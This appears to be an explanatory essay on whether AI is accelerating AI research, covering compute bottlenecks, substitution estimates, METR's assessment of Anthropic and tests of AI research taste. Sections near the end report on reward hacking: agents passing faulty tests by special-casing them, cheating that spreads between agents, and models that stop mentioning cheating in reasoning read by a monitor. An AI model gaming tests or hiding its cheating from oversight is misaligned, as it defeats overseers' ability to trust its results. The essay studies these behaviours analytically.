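Even if AI made research labour 20 times as productive, AI research would not go 20 times as fast. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and working faster doesn't give them more chips. As coding gets quicker, research compute is probably becoming the scarcest input at the leading companies. This shortage weakens the feedback loop but has not stopped progress from speeding up, and we can't tell from the available data whether it eventually will.

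### Why an idea needs a training run

To test whether models learn faster from easy texts first, a team has to train one model on the sorted texts and another on the same texts in random order, then compare them. It cannot find the answer by reading its code. A common measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage.

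One comparison is rarely enough. Suppose the team tests both versions at three sizes and runs each combination four times to average out luck, which makes 24 training runs. An AI agent might write the code for them in ten minutes instead of two days, but the runs need as many chip-hours as before. If the team uses the saved time to design more experiments, the queue for the chips gets longer. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, expects faster coding to make hardware more of a constraint in this way.

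### How companies divide their chips

An AI company needs chips to run its own AI agents, as well as for experiments, final training and serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat the computing power for running AI researchers and the computing power for their experiments as separate inputs, either of which could run short. A company that doubles its number of agents needs more chips to run them, and may have to take those chips from experiments.

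Companies have published little about how they divide computing power between research and training. Whitfill and Wu cite a news report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. Such a ratio depends heavily on what a company counts as research, since a trial run at nearly full size could count as either. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company uses 66 percent of its computing power for research and development on more capable models, or 20 percent if it agrees to slow down. These numbers illustrate a form of public disclosure and are not estimates of what any company does.

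Total spending is better known. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. These totals include the chips that serve customers, so research compute may have grown faster or more slowly.

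### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu used what AI companies had bought to estimate whether research compute and labour are complements, so that a fixed supply of chips would cap progress, or substitutes. When one input becomes cheaper, a buyer who can easily use it in place of the other will buy much more of it. Their basic equation is

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

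where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using six times as much compute per employee, σ is about 2.6, because 2 to the power of 2.6 is about 6. If they keep compute per employee the same, σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu had data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That made 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee rose steeply. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

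But realistic experiments also needed more computing power as companies' best models grew, which may be why companies bought the extra compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of near-full-size experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without running more large experiments would add nothing.

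The same purchases can produce both answers, as a hypothetical laboratory illustrates. Over several years, its wages double, the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was, and its best model needs 100 times as much compute as before. The laboratory keeps the same number of researchers and runs the same number of full-size experiments, so its research compute rises 100-fold.

| Input | Price relative to wages | Amount per researcher | σ |
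|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Falls to a twentieth | Rises 100-fold | 1.5 |
| Full-size experiments | Rises fivefold | Unchanged | 0 |

An economist would conclude that the laboratory readily replaced thinking with compute if they counted chips, but that it needed experiments however much they cost if they counted experiments instead.

### Why the data cannot decide

There is a case for each version. If raw compute were the right input, allowing for the size of the companies' largest models should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. But the experiment version relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on the one report about OpenAI.

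That assumption matters a great deal because it makes the number of full-size experiments constant. The experiment version is meant to show how companies trade off researchers against experiments, but nobody observed how many experiments the companies ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

They also repeated both calculations with different data and methods.

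| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjustment using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, which is true of the experiment version. But calculating compute prices differently lowers the raw-compute estimate from a value that indicates strong substitutes to slightly below the borderline of 1.

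Companies were also hiring people, raising pay and training larger models all at once, which makes it hard to separate a response to prices from general growth. And the data end before coding agents took over much of the programming, so they describe how people used compute. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials. For example, a company could give some research teams extra chips and others extra staff, then compare what they discover.

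Better records would also help. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models as one of the three biggest unknowns. Anthropic has started to publish three measures, including compute allocation, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### Ten times the labour

Without a reliable estimate, forecasters often assume something in between. Ryan Greenblatt's formula, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is

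algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Formulas of this form have a σ of exactly 1. "Labour" here means how fast the staff work. Greenblatt thinks hiring ten times as many people would help much less than having the same people work ten times as fast.

Suppose AI makes labour ten times as productive and research compute stays fixed. Progress becomes 10^0.55 = 3.5 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, the speed-up rises to 3.5 × 2^0.45 = 4.8 times. To reach a tenfold speed-up, it would also need ten times as much compute.

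Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table includes these, along with two cases that keep the weights of 0.55 and 0.45 but treat the inputs as complements or substitutes.

| Assumption | Labour × 10 | Labour × 10, compute × 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's exponents | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Labour exponent 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Labour exponent 0.7 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 2.0 | 3.6 |
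| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.8 | 5.6 |

For a tenfold rise in labour, a low labour exponent and moderate complementarity give almost the same speed-up, but the results differ more as labour grows. With an exponent of 0.3, a thousandfold rise in labour would make progress eight times as fast, and more labour would always help. In the complements row, progress could never become more than about 2.2 times as fast without more compute. We can therefore learn little from today's fairly modest speed-ups about whether there is a ceiling at higher levels of labour. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

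Algorithmic progress is also only part of overall progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. If algorithmic progress becomes 3.5 times as fast, overall progress becomes ⅔ × 3.5 + ⅓ = 2.7 times as fast. By this estimate, labour must become 5.3 times as productive to double the pace of overall progress. Kwa gets a lower productivity figure, 3.5 times, by applying the exponent directly to overall progress.

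*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches a similar result by giving labour and research compute equal weight. Labour then has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up in algorithmic progress, so doubling overall progress takes roughly four to nine times as much labour. Cotra adds that a company moving twice as fast uses up the easier ideas twice as fast, so it might need a tenfold increase in labour to keep up the doubled pace for several months.

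Anthropic's statement earlier in 2026 implied a much tighter limit. The company estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fortyfold gain in labour would make overall progress more than five times as fast. It would only double progress if the labour exponent were about 0.25, which would make research compute three times as important as labour. Greenblatt doubted this and suggested that the staff survey might have captured general impressions rather than any exact kind of uplift.

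### Did Anthropic's speed-up come from AI or from chips?

By November, METR had tentatively attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share at less than half, arguing that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as its researchers got faster. With Greenblatt's formula, the argument goes as follows:

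- AI doubles research labour. With the same chips, algorithmic progress becomes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast.
- An extra chip is now worth 1.46 times as much as before, because researchers have more ideas for it to test.
- The company keeps adding chips until the last one is worth only what it costs. If the price stays the same, this happens when research compute has doubled too.
- Algorithmic progress has now doubled, since 1.46 × 1.37 = 2.

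On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of this doubling and compute for 45 percent. If METR's 80 percent covers both, AI labour accounts for 0.55 × 80 = 44 percent of the whole speed-up, and research compute for another 36 percent.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. But training compute is separate from the compute used for research. One Anthropic researcher described being held up only by "ideas & compute", and no longer by code, according to *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

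The weakness of the argument is that Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of what it did. Barlark lists several objections that Tadepalli considers:

- Extra chips may get more expensive, because Anthropic has to take them from training or from paying customers. For AI to deserve 80 percent of the credit, the cost of an extra chip would have to become about 2.5 times as high with every doubling of research compute. Anthropic would then respond to a doubling of labour by adding only about 23 percent more compute.
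- Anthropic may have been slow to move chips to research. To give AI 80 percent, it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a whole year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a company for which compute is so important.
- Labour may matter more than the formula implies. But Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests that labour's share is below 55 percent, if anything.

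The objection about cost is the most serious. In 2026 Anthropic was also serving a fast-growing number of customers, so every chip it gave to research had another profitable use. Only Anthropic could say whether the cost rose as steeply as 2.5 times per doubling.

Part of the disagreement is about which gains to attribute to AI. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI indirectly caused the speed-up from those chips too, and METR may have counted it that way. This is reasonable when estimating what would have happened without AI. But chips are an outside input, so a speed-up that depends on adding them does not count towards self-sustaining acceleration. With a fixed number of chips, the doubled labour in the example would have made algorithmic progress 1.46 times as fast, not twice as fast.

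Tadepalli's account would also make the speed-up easier to reconcile with modest estimates of uplift. Doubling the speed of overall progress requires algorithmic progress to become 2.5 times as fast. A 2.5-fold rise in both labour and research compute would be enough, and 2.5 is within the range that Kwa's calculation supports. Without extra research compute, labour would have to rise 5.3-fold.

It also weakens an argument that compute does not tightly limit progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that some economists expect progress to go no faster than its scarcest input allows. Davidson writes that compute growth had not sped up, and if only labour had grown faster, the doubled pace of progress would refute those economists. But if Anthropic's research compute did grow faster than before, they would have predicted the doubling. Davidson wrote this before Tadepalli's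 post, and already thought that compute might become a bottleneck later.

### Getting more from the same chips

Testing ideas on small models first partly avoids the limit on computing power. Suppose a company's research compute is a third of what it takes to train its largest model. The company could not run one full-size experiment, but it could run 333 experiments that each use a thousandth of the compute.

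Companies already use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, so doing this does not automatically remove the limit. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to predict from small experiments does not affect whether an explosion is possible. It multiplies the number of useful experiments once, and the company then faces the same bottleneck at a higher level. An improving ability could keep multiplying that number. If AI systems could make reliable predictions from experiments at a thousandth of full size where people need a hundredth, the same chips would run ten times as many useful experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, that would give a speed-up of 10^0.45, or about 2.8.

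Anthropic's Science of Scaling team works on this problem. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, describes the job in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models". Part of the job is reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute.

Choosing experiments more carefully also saves compute, up to a point. Imagine that researchers have 100 ideas, five of which work, and that every test uses the same amount of compute. If they could recognise half of the bad ideas without testing them, they would need about 53 tests instead of 100, which is nearly as good as having twice as many chips. If they could recognise every bad idea, they would still have to test the five good ones to be sure, so better judgement can reduce the compute needed by at most a factor of 20.

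More efficient code is the most direct remedy, and AI systems are already good at writing it. If an agent makes the training software twice as fast, the company can run twice as many experiments of a given size. But it can also train a final model with twice as much effective computing power. If it does, and experiments have to grow with the final model, each full-size experiment takes twice as much effective computing power and the number of them stays the same. Whitfill and Wu build this into their experiment version, which is one reason that version is so pessimistic.

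A company can also buy more chips, much as Koza's group relied on ever faster machines. This has worked well so far, but the growth then depends on investors, chip factories and power stations as well as AI.

### Improvements that appear only at scale

Small experiments can be misleading. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a method introduced in 2019. When a language model writes, it stores information about every earlier word in memory. It normally stores many separate sets of this information, and multi-query attention replaces them with one shared set. Researchers at first tested the method mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to bring little benefit. It became very useful as models grew and memory ran short, and developers adopted it in several large models, including Google's PaLM.

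A company that judged ideas only by small tests might well have rejected this one, and an AI system that ran such tests a hundred times as fast would reach the same decision sooner.

Such cases may be common among the improvements that matter most. According to Epoch AI, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute used for training. Suppose a new design saves 10 percent of the compute for a small model and two thirds for a very large one. As companies train larger models, the measured gain from algorithms rises from 1.1-fold to threefold, although nobody has discovered anything new. That kind of progress would stop if training runs stopped growing.

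The evidence for this is far from conclusive. Epoch AI adds that better training data may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress, and that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change the estimates nearly tenfold. Davidson thinks keeping the scale of training fixed might slow algorithmic progress considerably, but sees METR's failure to find any bottleneck ahead as evidence against this. METR's finding covers only about a year, during which Anthropic can presumably keep buying chips.

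### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

Kaplan's article suggests that the limit is somewhat looser. It reports that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable available at the time. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

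Such a run would cost roughly $140 million, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. This assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, so that 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. Even a research budget of $1 billion a quarter, if Anthropic has one, would pay for about seven experiments at full size. The run's small share of Anthropic's spending contrasts sharply with the report about OpenAI in 2024, in which training cost three times as much as research. The companies may spend differently, or OpenAI's "training" may have included many runs besides the final ones.

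The result fits a remark by a METR staff member, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The staff member wrote that a very large part of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it. But research produces these efficient methods, and finding them may have taken a great many experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

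Records from 2025 and 2026 could therefore be much more informative than those Whitfill and Wu had. If companies buy research compute mainly to keep up with larger models, they should have bought less of it per researcher once their training runs stopped growing. If they kept buying more, they must have had another use for it, such as testing the extra ideas that AI helped them produce. Telling these explanations apart would require data on how many experiments each company ran, how large they were and how much of the work AI did.

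## Can AI systems tell which of their results are good?

When research compute is scarce, every experiment on a bad idea uses compute that could have tested a better one. People judged the output of earlier program generators, and even EURISKO relied on Lenat to throw out its worthless heuristics. If AI agents produce far more results than people can read, the agents will have to do much of the judging themselves.

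Suppose an agent reports that models learn faster when they start with easy texts. Its code may have sorted the texts wrongly, the code may be right but the improvement due to luck, or the improvement may be real but too small to justify the computing power used. Avoiding the last mistake takes research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. AI systems are better at some of these three kinds of judgement than others.

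### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests catch many mistakes in code but miss much that an experienced programmer would object to. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 bug fixes by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. About 90% of the fixes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench, a standard set of real bug reports.

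The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, as they accepted only 68 percent of a set of human fixes that the projects had adopted. Some of the AI fixes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the bug at all.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a rejected fix. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the proportion is probably out of date. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that many of its staff considered Claude's code about as good as human code. It also reported that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of its most open-ended coding sessions in May, up from 26 percent six months earlier. But a Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded, so the figure is only as reliable as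 that model's judgement.

### Experiments that prove little

Research code can work perfectly and still give a misleading result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

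The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own. They dropped these after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the failures as findings. These failures were weak evidence against the ideas, because a very small test will often show no effect even if there is one.

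The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So AI models could recognise many of the faults, but neither agent started again, even though both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

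Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

### AI-written papers in review

AI-written papers have done somewhat better with reviewers who did not know their origin. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports on three papers written by the team's system, The AI Scientist, and submitted to a workshop at a major conference in 2025. One scored 6.33, above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold. But the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, so about two of three average papers would have been accepted. People had also picked the three from a larger number of attempts, and the team thought none was good enough for the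 main conference.

The team also built an Automated Reviewer and tested it on human-written papers whose acceptance decisions were known. The human figures in the table come from an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers.

| Mistake | Automated Reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a paper that the conference accepted | 17% | 52% |
| Accepts a paper that the conference rejected | 52% | 17% |

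Averaged over the two kinds of paper, the Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers are each right about 66 percent of the time, which is why Yamada and colleagues call them comparable. But the difference in their error rates matters a lot in a research loop, because most ideas fail. If 10 of 100 results were good, the Automated Reviewer would approve about 8 good results and 47 bad ones at these error rates, while the human reviewers would approve about 5 good ones and 15 bad ones. Research that built on the automated approvals would rest on a bad result 85 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the human ones.

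Neither is a good filter, and conference decisions are themselves an unreliable standard. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

Automated reviewers can do better than this, and may have improved. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform where AI scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 78 percent of the time and did not favour AI-written papers. But a system that writes for an automated reviewer can learn what earns high scores. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites tests in which entirely fabricated papers scored high enough for acceptance, and others in which rewording a paper without changing its reported content changed its score.

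*ScientistOne* (2026) gives a less sinister example. An automated reviewer accepted 6 of 15 papers by the ScientistOne system, against 2 of 15 for the best earlier system. The two systems' algorithms were about equally good. ScientistOne's higher scores came from what it did after finding its algorithm, such as making its claims easier to verify. This improves the papers but adds little to *k*, the feedback gain, because an algorithm speeds up the next round only by working well.

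### Measuring research taste

Most tests of AI in research cover software engineering and neglect the choice of ideas, as Chan and colleagues pointed out in March 2026. Several groups have since tried to measure this skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures taste by how much compute it saves, so a researcher who reaches the same result with half as many hours of experiments has twice the taste.

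The test used eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code, so the model's programming skill made little difference. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

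Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It would typically match the expert's final result after about 17 hours instead of 40. A run cost $282 on average, while a human attempt cost $9,123.

This is strong evidence that models can choose experiments well, provided someone has chosen the problem and supplied a fast, accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied from run to run and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

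None of the 540 AI submissions that were classified contained a truly new component. The human submissions didn't either, so this shows little about whether humans or AI systems are more inventive.

Without a score, researchers can only compare a model's preferences with people's. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their ratings. Keeping only clear and confident preferences left 92 pairs of proposals. A different researcher would pick the preferred proposal about 77 percent of the time. Fable 5 picked it 60 percent of the time, and other leading models scored as low as 41 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. With 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be off by 10 points.

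An AI system can agree with experts and still be wrong, though. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts and a language model could tell which of two published ideas had done better in experiments. Five of the 25 experts in language research voted on each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right on 22, slightly worse than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 older pairs and could look up papers was right on 29.

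A lead of seven pairs is not conclusive, and choosing the best expert on each topic would have raised the human total to 27. But the system was also right on 77 percent of a larger set of 1,585 pairs, and on about 64 percent for unpublished ideas. The experts in *TASTE* may therefore have agreed with one another without being much better at predicting what would work.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests where the models' preferences differ from people's. It compares proposals that AI agents wrote from the research literature up to 2025 with papers that people in the same areas published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions people later pursued than at turning them into the concrete methods people chose. Some of those differences may be mistakes and others good ideas that nobody has tried.

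### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task. The EURISKO heuristic that added its own name to other heuristics' discoveries was an early case. A modern coding agent might write a program that recognises a particular test and prints the answer needed to pass it.

In a single project, this wastes time until somebody notices. The problem is more serious if a company trains its next model on the attempts that pass, because cheats pass more often than honest attempts. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts are cheats, which always pass, and a third of the 90 honest attempts pass. Cheats are then 10 of the 40 passing attempts, or 25 percent. If the next model imitates those attempts, it cheats 25 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, the model after that cheats 50 percent of the time, and the next one 75 percent, while the pass rate rises in every round.

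In this example, a reviewer who catches exactly two thirds of the cheats keeps the proportion at 10 percent, and one who catches more reduces it. A loop can therefore tolerate imperfect reviewers if they catch enough cheats. But punishing a model for the cheats a reviewer catches can teach it to hide them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites experiments in which models were trained partly on the verdicts of a monitor that read their reasoning. Under strong pressure to score well, models kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

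### Cheating that spreads among agents

Vaid also shows that agents can pick up cheating from one another without any training. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit a particular test and told agents to stop and report the problem if they couldn't finish. Many agents could also see their teammates' submissions. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

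| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an audit had later overturned | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The AI reviewer in the last row approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw those cheats copied the idea. Accurate review is therefore not enough to stop cheating from spreading if other agents can still read the rejected work.

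Agents also cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. In teams told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Over the next three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share to 12 percent. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always persist. In teams where the system had already accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite warnings.

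These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where most tests are correct and an honest agent can pass. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. In another group's experiment, however, an earlier Claude model copied cheats readily. Nobody yet knows whether accepted cheats would cause lasting damage if they got into a model's training data.

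### A loop that runs on scores

Even if AI systems never become good at judging results that have no score, they could still speed up their own development, because much of the work that makes AI systems more efficient can be scored. A team can time a routine, count the chip-hours a training run takes, or measure how well a model predicts text.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on the narrow ones. In the earlier invented example, where the total elasticity is 1.3, efficiency accelerates if that figure holds for narrow capabilities, no matter how little the systems improve at writing a legal brief or running a school.

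Broad capabilities may then fall behind. In this example, efficiency grows 50 percent a year at first and 62 percent a year once it has doubled. If broad capabilities initially grow 0.8 percent for each 1 percent growth in efficiency (an elasticity of 0.8), they grow 40 percent a year. If that elasticity has halved by the time efficiency doubles, perhaps because good training data for such work has run out, their growth falls to 0.4 × 62, or about 25 percent a year. Outsiders would see AI progress slow while the companies' own measures showed efficiency growing faster.

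The boundary is less sharp than in the model. Skills that AI systems learn on scored tasks may carry over to others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include much of mathematics and programming too. Anthropic makes a related argument that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

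That argument is plausible for a few years of progress, but it depends on the scores continuing to measure something useful. Agents that optimise a score for long enough tend to find its flaws, as they did in Vaid's experiments. Someone then has to notice that the score has stopped tracking real progress and choose a better one, which takes the kind of judgement the loop was supposed to do without.

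### Are models becoming better judges?

Models are also becoming better judges, in some respects quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency on *TasteVal* doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and about every three months from then on. The models' final results improved more steadily, doubling about every 15 months throughout. Recent models have therefore improved mainly in how fast they reach a good result, and less in how good their final result is.

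Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with win rates of 64 and 20 percent would propose the better next step 42 percent of the time.

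Models are also getting better at predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn had models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half of the gap between repeating the previous score and the most accurate forecast that random variation would allow. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a very small model trained on records of fewer than a thousand training runs could forecast how a run would end as accurately as Claude Opus 5. A company could use such forecasts to stop poor runs early and free up chips. The forecasts did not yet help with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), where continuing the runs that were already ahead worked as well.

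Models' judgement is improving fastest where they can train on thousands of recorded outcomes. It may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking, so far fewer of those outcomes are available. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) instead uses citations as a sign of a paper's importance. Its judge model improved with more data and larger model sizes, and its predictions also held for later papers and for fields it had not trained on. But people also cite papers because they are fashionable or easy to build on, so a research system trained to score highly with this judge might learn to propose popular ideas instead of important ones.

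## Is the present loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The present loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Anthropic's models have lately been improving about twice as fast as before, and AI seems to be the main reason. But by a rough calibration, the loop has a little over half the strength it would need to keep speeding up without more staff or chips. The data behind that estimate are poor and the loop is getting stronger, so it may be closer to the threshold than estimated.

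### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, and Lorica points out that it did not give METR unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models.

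METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

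The main evidence METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The table shows how much faster scores have risen since October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
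| Including other companies' models | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores suggest, in which case part of the speed-up is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than other companies do, which would make comparisons between them misleading.

The main estimate also relies on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results from released models alone could be explained by a single jump, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise steady progress at the old rate. Adding the newest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single jump a much worse explanation.

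A speed-up of this size can happen without AI doing the research. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared in September 2024. Models without this ability had gained 6 points a year. A new kind of training more than doubled the pace while AI was doing little of the research. METR's comparison period begins six months before that change, so it may include some unusually slow progress. METR lists this among the ways it could be wrong.

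The tests also have less room to show further gains, because Anthropic's models get close to full marks on more and more of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Tadepalli objected that extra research compute explains much of the acceleration. If so, AI's share would be less than half.

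METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions might come soon.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. This evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw everything might not reach the same conclusion.

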